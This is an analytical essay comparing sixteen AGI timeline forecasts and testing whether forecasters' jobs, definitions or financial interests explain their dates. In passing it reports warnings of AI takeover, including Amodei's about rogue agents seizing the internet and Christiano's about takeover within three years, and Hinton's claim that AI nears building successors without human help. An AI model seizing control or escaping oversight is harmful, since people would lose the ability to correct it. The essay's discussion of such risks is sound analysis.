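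| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The February date needs the most caution because it depends on a small and unusual part of the model. The full model simulates many possible futures with different assumptions, and the group kept only the few that matched the new estimate. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. The other methods agree fairly well, but most of them rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

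The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved both later and earlier. When it was published in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. They moved their dates later during 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would keep even if it meant losing all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that by August the group's dates had become only slightly earlier.

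The group has also graded its own scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace the scenario described, and in July the group raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70% to 90% and calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. But the scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

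They have had more trouble with AI's boost to research, which now matters most to their forecast. In early 2026 they estimated that the boost was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. By November they put it five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's contribution rose very suddenly, or at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

Other independent observers also moved their dates earlier that month. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported on experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment, wrote that a simple extrapolation of its results implied superintelligence within a year (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The podcaster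 Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There’s No Time*). Mowshowitz notes that many people were responding to the same METR report, so their agreement does not count as independent confirmation.

He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their research was going.

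Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects more strongly. He had largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but he argues that they bear only on the automation of AI research. To go on to build AI that outperforms experts at everything, companies may need data from medicine, law or engineering that coding skill cannot produce. People who expect a long wait usually expect it at this stage, which METR did not study. This seems right, and it leaves the group's forecast for AI researchers better supported than its forecast for all expert work.

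Tadepalli also suspects that AI contributed less to Anthropic's faster progress than the AI Futures Project assumed. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR had not ruled out that extra computing power contributed. If computing power and AI had contributed equally to a doubling of the pace, each would have made research about 1.4 times as fast, well short of the project's assumed 1.7. He adds that Google DeepMind had caught up with its rivals in public models, though its own figures suggested that it had automated less of its research than Anthropic. That would be surprising if automation already determined which company leads.

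### From short forecasts to AGI dates

A forecaster can be right about next year's models and badly wrong about AGI, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Superforecasters earned their reputation on elections and wars, but they underestimated AI more than people with no such record. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) raises a similar problem for AI systems that make forecasts. These systems now match or beat the best people on traditional questions, but researchers still need to learn how quickly that success fades on less familiar ones.

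The questions in Todd's 18 months also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would. Scores in mathematics and programming, the length of software tasks and company revenue all rose partly because AI was improving quickly. Anyone who expected fast progress did well on most of the questions, whether from good judgement or habitual optimism. Distinguishing the two would require a slowdown that the good forecasters predicted.

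Small errors also grow the further ahead a forecast looks. Suppose that AI can complete three-hour tasks today, and that one forecaster expects this time horizon to double every four months and another every six. Six months from now they expect 8.5 hours and 6 hours, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. But if an automated coder needs a time horizon of a working year, about 2,000 hours, the first forecaster expects it in just over three years and the second in nearly five.

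Nobody knows whether a working year is the right threshold, either. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Short-range forecasts can test how fast models are improving but not how good a model has to be, because no model has yet reached the threshold.

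AGI dates also depend on politics, which even good AI forecasters have predicted poorly. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed a scenario for 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and AI assistants. He also predicted a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological systems, neither of which happened as he described. *AI 2027* also wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI companies' research by mid-2026, when DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The AI Futures Project's dates depend on another political assumption, that governments won't slow AI development.

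## Whether the divide is executives versus independents

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and works for no AI company, expects AGI sooner than Amodei, who runs one. LeCun founded an AI company and expects a longer wait than most of his rivals. Two exceptions can't refute a general pattern of executives expecting AGI sooner than independents, so a fair test needs a longer list of people from both groups.

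### Company leaders who disagree

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers use, declared twice in 2026 that AGI had arrived, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In March, he pointed to the popularity of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and said an AI could run a company worth $1 billion, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call in August, he called the milestone senseless and said AGI was already here for certain tasks. He made the second declaration in September while praising GPT-6 Astra.

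程 also quotes Huang as saying there is zero chance that thousands of agents could build a company like Nvidia by themselves. The article dates the remark to September, but it closely matches what he said in March. An AI that can run a small company but has no chance of building a large one might meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but it would not meet Hassabis's.

Huang resigned in November, and NVIDIA then reinstated him as president, chief executive and board member. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was away for less than two weeks, and that the board reinstated him after input from the US government left it confident he posed no national security risk. Huang was chief executive when he made both declarations.

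Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was five to 20 years away, or between November 2030 and November 2045. Sutskever once led chants of "Feel the AGI!", but this is now one of the widest ranges any company leader gives. He expected the industry's current approach to go some distance and then stall. He gave no date for his prediction that AI will one day do everything people can, quoted in *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026).

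Two Chinese founders gave different answers in 2024. Robin Li of Baidu said in Paris in May that AI as smart as a human was more than ten years away, and that nobody knew how to achieve it. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in July that AGI might be two, five or ten years away, but would come within our lifetimes. Both statements predate the reasoning models, including DeepSeek's own, that changed many other people's minds, so they are weak evidence of what either man thinks now.

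Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI agents. In April 2025 he expected that AI would not be able to fully replace a remote worker until at least 2045. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises his November 2026 debate with Kokotajlo. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Patel found that they agreed on a lot, including that either probability was high enough to require serious planning.

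### Independents who disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. In September 2026, according to 程, he still thought superintelligence might take five to ten years. Three weeks later, in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), he told the *Guardian* that people were creating "alien beings" and had only a couple of years to adapt. The two statements are compatible, since people might need to adapt well before superintelligence arrives.

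By mid-November he was saying that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, according to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, so he may have shortened his estimate again, though he gave no new figure. He also thinks AI is close to developing its own successors without human help, as Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

Huang said in September that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. He has a point about at least one, Hinton's 2016 claim that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists. But Huang was objecting to Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, and nobody can tell yet whether that estimate is right.

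Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and retired professor at New York University, has long argued that language models need to be combined with other methods. In May 2022, after Musk predicted AGI by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not arrive by then. He proposed five tests, and Musk would win if AI passed any three by the end of 2029:

- follow a film well enough to explain what is going on
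- do the same for a novel
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk didn't take the bet. AI can now do much of what Marcus described for code and proofs, but it is still far from doing the kitchen work. If Musk had accepted, the result might depend on films and novels and on how strictly the judges interpreted "reliably". Marcus could therefore lose a bet on terms he set himself while AI still fell far short of Hassabis's definition.

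Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the question. In their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish advances in AI methods from the products companies build with them and from the adoption of those products. They expect the main economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did, because organisations change slowly. They have also argued that AGI is not a milestone, because no particular level of ability would bring sudden effects. They could accept everything Brockman said about Astra's abilities without changing their forecast, as could someone using Nadella's growth test.

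### Sixteen forecasts compared

The table gives each person's most recent date for AGI by his own definition. Narayanan and Kapoor share a row because they write together. The table omits Nadella, who has given no date, and Suleyman, whose recent dates are for digital office work. It also omits Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor who, according to 程, says he doesn't know when AGI will arrive and that benchmarks can't show whether it has.

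| Person | What is to arrive | Newest date | Probability | Are language models enough? | Commercial interest | Sees a frontier company's unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | AGI | About September 2026 | Not given | Yes | Sells frontier models | Yes |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI | End of 2026 | Not given | Yes, with medium-sized breakthroughs | Sells frontier models | Yes |
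| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AGI | Already here | Not given | Yes | Sells chips to AI companies | Not known |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026 or 2027 | Not given | Yes | Sells frontier models | Yes |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Powerful AI | Early 2029 | About 50% | Yes | Sells frontier models | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI | October 2028 to October 2029 | Not given | As a base, with perhaps one or two breakthroughs | Sells frontier models | Yes |
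| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | AGI | July 2026, 2029 or 2034 (said in 2024) | Not given | Probably | Releases and sells models | Only his own company's |
| Ilya Sutskever, SSI | AI that learns like a person, then surpasses people | November 2030 to November 2045 (said in 2025) | Not given | No | Raises money for another approach | Only his own company's |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Human-level AI | After October 2031, at best | Not given | No | Raises money for another approach | Only his own company's |
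| Robin Li, Baidu | AGI | After May 2034 (said in 2024) | Not given | Not as they stood | Sells models | Only his own company's |
| Ege Erdil, Mechanize | Full automation | 2040 | 50% | Yes, with far more computing power and data | Sells to AI developers | Not known |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI better than any expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% | Yes | Runs a nonprofit | No |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, writer | Superhuman AI researcher | By the end of 2028 | Just under 50% for 2027 alone | Yes | Newsletter | No |
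| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | Superintelligence | September 2031 to September 2036 | Not given | Yes | None known | No |
| Gary Marcus, writer | AGI | After 2029 (said in 2022) | Not given | No | Books and newsletter | No |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton | Large economic effects | Decades away | Not given | No | Book and newsletter | No |

Nine forecasts are early and seven are late, if "early" means that the date, or the middle of the range, falls before 2030. Liang is the hardest to place, and he counts as early only because the middle of his three figures is July 2029. Moving the cutoff to the end of 2030 would not reclassify anyone, except perhaps Marcus, whose bet stops at 2029.

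### Five ways to divide them

Guessing "early" for all 16 people would be wrong for seven of them. A way of dividing them is useful only if it leads to fewer wrong guesses.

| Who should be early | Exceptions | Number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Sutskever, LeCun, Li and Erdil are late; Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz are early | 6 |
| People with an undemanding definition | Li and Marcus are late; Musk, Amodei, Hassabis, Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz have demanding definitions and are early | 7 |
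| People who think language models are enough | Hinton and Erdil are late | 2 |
| People who profit if language models seem close to AGI | Li and Erdil are late; Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz are early | 4 |
| People who see a frontier company's unreleased models | Huang, Liang, Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz don't, or may not, and are early | 4 |

A person's job predicts whether they expect AGI early or late barely better than guessing. Seven of the 11 company leaders expect it early, compared with two of the five independents. That difference would disappear if one leader switched from early to late and one independent switched from late to early.

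How someone defines AGI predicts when they expect it no better than guessing, even though the definitions differ widely. A definition counts here as demanding if AI must surpass top experts or match people at everything. Narayanan and Kapoor also count as demanding because no threshold would satisfy them. If definitions explained the dates, people with more demanding ones should expect AGI later, but Kokotajlo and Musk have demanding definitions and expect it very soon.

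Definitions do help explain who thinks AGI is already here or weeks away, since Brockman, Huang and Altman all use loose ones. Altman uses other terms just as flexibly. In the summer he said that the singularity had already begun, but on a podcast released on 6 December he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

The best predictor of an early or late date is whether someone thinks language models, extended with more training and tools, are enough to reach AGI. All five rows for people who think they aren't enough have late dates. Assigning the nine early dates at random would produce that result about once in 200 tries. Hassabis is a borderline case, and counting him among the doubters would raise the number of exceptions to three.

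This result is less impressive than it looks, because the belief and the date are closely related. Someone who thinks the industry already has the right method will tend to expect results soon, and anyone sorting these people by belief already knows their dates. Still, the belief doesn't always come with an early date. Erdil thinks present methods can reach AGI but will need far more computing power and data than Amodei expects. Hinton has argued for years that language models understand what they are saying, yet his latest range for superintelligence starts in 2031.

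Commercial position explains the disagreement better than job title does, because company leaders don't all sell the same thing. LeCun and Sutskever raise money by saying that the leading companies need new ideas. Globes suggested in August that the first product from Sutskever's company, SSI, might be a language model. If it is, Sutskever will become the fifth exception to this pattern.

All five people with access to unreleased models expect AGI early, compared with only four of the other 11. They may have seen something convincing. But the same five also run or lead frontier companies, so the table can't show whether the models or their jobs persuaded them. Nadella, who is not in the table, was planning for a surplus of computing power in early 2025, even though Microsoft had access to OpenAI's confidential research.

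### The argument from money

Critics of the companies have a simpler explanation, that executives shorten their timelines to raise money. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said that businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". According to the article, predictions of imminent AGI help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing.

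A hypothetical example shows how large the incentive could be. Suppose investors think a company will be worth $1 trillion on the day it builds AGI, and they want a return of 20% a year. If AGI is ten years away, they should pay about $162 billion for the whole company today. If it is three years away, they should pay about $579 billion. A chief executive who persuaded them of the nearer date would multiply the company's value by 3.6, even if its products stayed the same.

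*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial interests of the organisations trying to build it. The best example is the $100 billion profit test in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains why promises of AGI can survive disappointment. Hype about a product ends when the product fails, but what the paper calls deep hype concerns a transformation too distant and vague for anyone to check, so it can attract investment for much longer.

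Altman's year-end forecast fits half of this theory, because it is vague but not distant. Amodei and Hassabis fit it less well, because they describe demanding abilities and expect AI to have them within a few years. A chief executive who only wanted to keep investors hopeful would be safer promising AGI in 15 years than in two.

There is also some direct evidence about motives. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley as the company's policy and ethics adviser, and Hedley proposed a coalition of AI companies to avoid a dangerous race. He later told the *New Yorker* that Brockman kept asking: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Alexander reprints the passage in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). This is one man's memory of an argument nine years earlier, but it concerns Brockman, who later announced the AGI era. VandeHei similarly attributes Altman's fundraising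 to his ability to sell anyone on anything.

Huang is the clearest case, because he argued for buying chips both when he called AGI senseless and when he declared its arrival to another audience 11 days later. On the August earnings call, he told investors that companies needed more computing power to increase their profits from AI. TechSpot noted that he later praised Astra partly by saying that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and would soon have 400,000 more.

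### Replies to it

People who expect a long wait also have financial interests. LeCun's company is worth billions of dollars and would be worth much less if investors decided that language models were enough to reach AGI. Marcus, Narayanan, Kapoor, Hanna and Bender have all published books critical of the industry. None of this makes them wrong, but a reader who discounts Altman's forecast because he profits from early dates should discount LeCun's somewhat too.

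Another reply is that some people with no AI company to promote expect AGI just as soon. Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, a refusal that Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in equity. He still expected AGI early after he left. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings and left OpenAI in 2021, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field also quotes him as seeing meaningful risks within six to 12 months. Christiano was describing risks rather than giving a date for AGI, but AI could hardly take over without being very capable.

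Alexander argues that leaders held these views before they had companies to promote. He cites a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei, who was not then working in technology, debated the risk from superintelligence. He also cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

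Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he has a position to defend. He is also answering a different accusation, that companies exaggerate the danger of AI. Marx (2026) makes that accusation in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, arguing that predictions of disaster win press coverage and impress investors. Someone can think AI is very dangerous and still expect it to be 40 years away, so Amodei's worries in 2013 are no evidence that he expected powerful AI by 2027. Shane Legg's record is much better evidence against the accusation about dates, because he published his forecast for the 2020s in 2009, a year before he co-founded DeepMind.

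Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Barfield that people who are optimistic about present methods are more likely to take jobs at the companies using them. If he is right, company leaders would expect AGI sooner than professors do even if everyone was honest and nobody changed their mind after being hired. His explanation also fits Kokotajlo, whose views did not become more cautious when he stopped being paid by OpenAI.

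### Amodei's slowdown as evidence

Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026 seems inconsistent with a plan to attract investors. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed with him in public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers also petitioned the US government for regulation. In December, Altman said that as a "natural-born tech accelerationist" he had found it hard to accept the need for limits, but that he now wanted them on how far AI may improve itself.

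This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. A company loses nothing by calling for a slowdown until the slowdown happens, and rules that only large companies can afford to follow would protect them from smaller rivals. Frightening statements may not put investors off either. In the essay, Amodei warned that large groups of rogue agents might seize control of the internet, perhaps in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Two months after the essay, investors eagerly bought Anthropic's shares. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Kennedy that it felt like "the last plane out of Saigon", a final chance to make money before something worse happened.

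Leaders' positions on the slowdown follow their commercial interests more closely than their predicted dates for AGI do. In *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, Martindale (2026) found that Western developers of frontier models favoured a slowdown, while supporters of freely downloadable models were much less keen. Huang, who would sell fewer chips if companies trained fewer models, called the worries "made up". He agrees with Brockman that AGI has arrived but disagrees with Brockman's chief executive about whether to slow down.

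### What money would predict

If executives shorten their dates for money, people who sell AI should on average predict earlier dates for AGI than people who don't. This holds in large groups. Barfield reports that more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The expert panel's median of 2050 is also decades later than the leaders' dates. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation predicts the same gap, so the gap isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

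If financial interest biases the leaders toward early dates, their checkable predictions should also have come true later than they said. According to Todd, they did, but only slightly, and people without a financial stake made larger errors in the opposite direction. A financial bias smaller than other forecasters' pessimism would not be a good reason to prefer those forecasters' dates.

If executives exaggerate their forecasts in public, they should be more cautious in private. The best evidence on this is METR's inspection of Anthropic, which found the company slightly bolder in private. However, this finding covers only one estimate at one company, and Anthropic had agreed to the inspection.

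Finally, dates should move closer when a company needs money. In January 2026, Hassabis, whose company can pay for research from its parent's advertising profits, gave later dates than Amodei, who had to raise money from investors, which fits the argument well. But by October Hassabis had moved to about the same date as Amodei, though the company had no new need for money and he had stopped running it. Amodei did not publish an earlier date for powerful AI in the months before Anthropic sold its shares.

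The argument that financial interests shape AGI forecasts therefore fits Huang and some of what OpenAI's leaders say. In those cases, the speakers have mostly loosened their definitions of AGI. The argument explains little about Amodei and Hassabis, who have kept strict definitions.

VandeHei's account of Amodei suggests a motive other than money. Amodei used to give every new employee a history of the atomic bomb, and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who urged the United States to build the bomb before Germany did. Someone who started a company because he thought a dangerous technology was coming soon would find it hard to decide later that it was further away.

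### Reasons to keep the old division

A reader may still want to know whether a forecaster runs an AI company. Company leaders know things that outsiders don't, which is a reason to give their forecasts more weight, but they also have a conflict of interest.

Suppose a reader gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2030, and an executive then predicts that it will. If the prediction is true, he would make it nine times out of ten. If it is false, he would make it six times out of ten, because it helps his company. His prediction should raise the reader's estimate only to 39%. An independent analyst who would make the same prediction six times out of ten if it were true and two times out of ten if it were false should raise the estimate from 30% to 56%, even though she misses more of the true cases.

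Now suppose that what the executive sees inside his company makes him more careful, so that he makes the prediction in only two of every ten cases where it is false. His forecast should then raise the reader's estimate to 66%, more than the analyst's does. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why running Anthropic or OpenAI can be a reason to trust someone's forecast more or to trust it less.

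Forecasts that go against the speaker's interest are the most informative. Erdil's business would benefit if investors thought full automation was close, but he predicts it will arrive in 2040. LeCun admits that language models are good at mathematics and programming. In January, Hassabis told an audience of politicians and business leaders that AGI might take ten years, while his closest competitor gave the same audience an estimate of two.

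### Who is missing

Most of the people in the table are there because journalists quote them, and journalists prefer bold claims. A professor who expects AGI in about 2045 and says so carefully rarely makes headlines, though she is closer than Kokotajlo or Marcus to the typical respondent in the expert panel. This selection makes the independents in the table look more divided than independents in general, and probably makes job title look less important than it is. The two Chinese leaders are an especially poor sample of a large industry, since their dates are more than two years old.

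The 16 forecasts are also not independent of one another. Altman, Brockman, Musk and Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, and Amodei and Kokotajlo worked there. Hinton supervised Sutskever's doctorate, and LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory early in his career. The forecasters who moved their dates in November 2026 were mostly responding to METR's findings at Anthropic. When independents rely on evidence from inside the companies, their early dates partly reflect what the companies have found.
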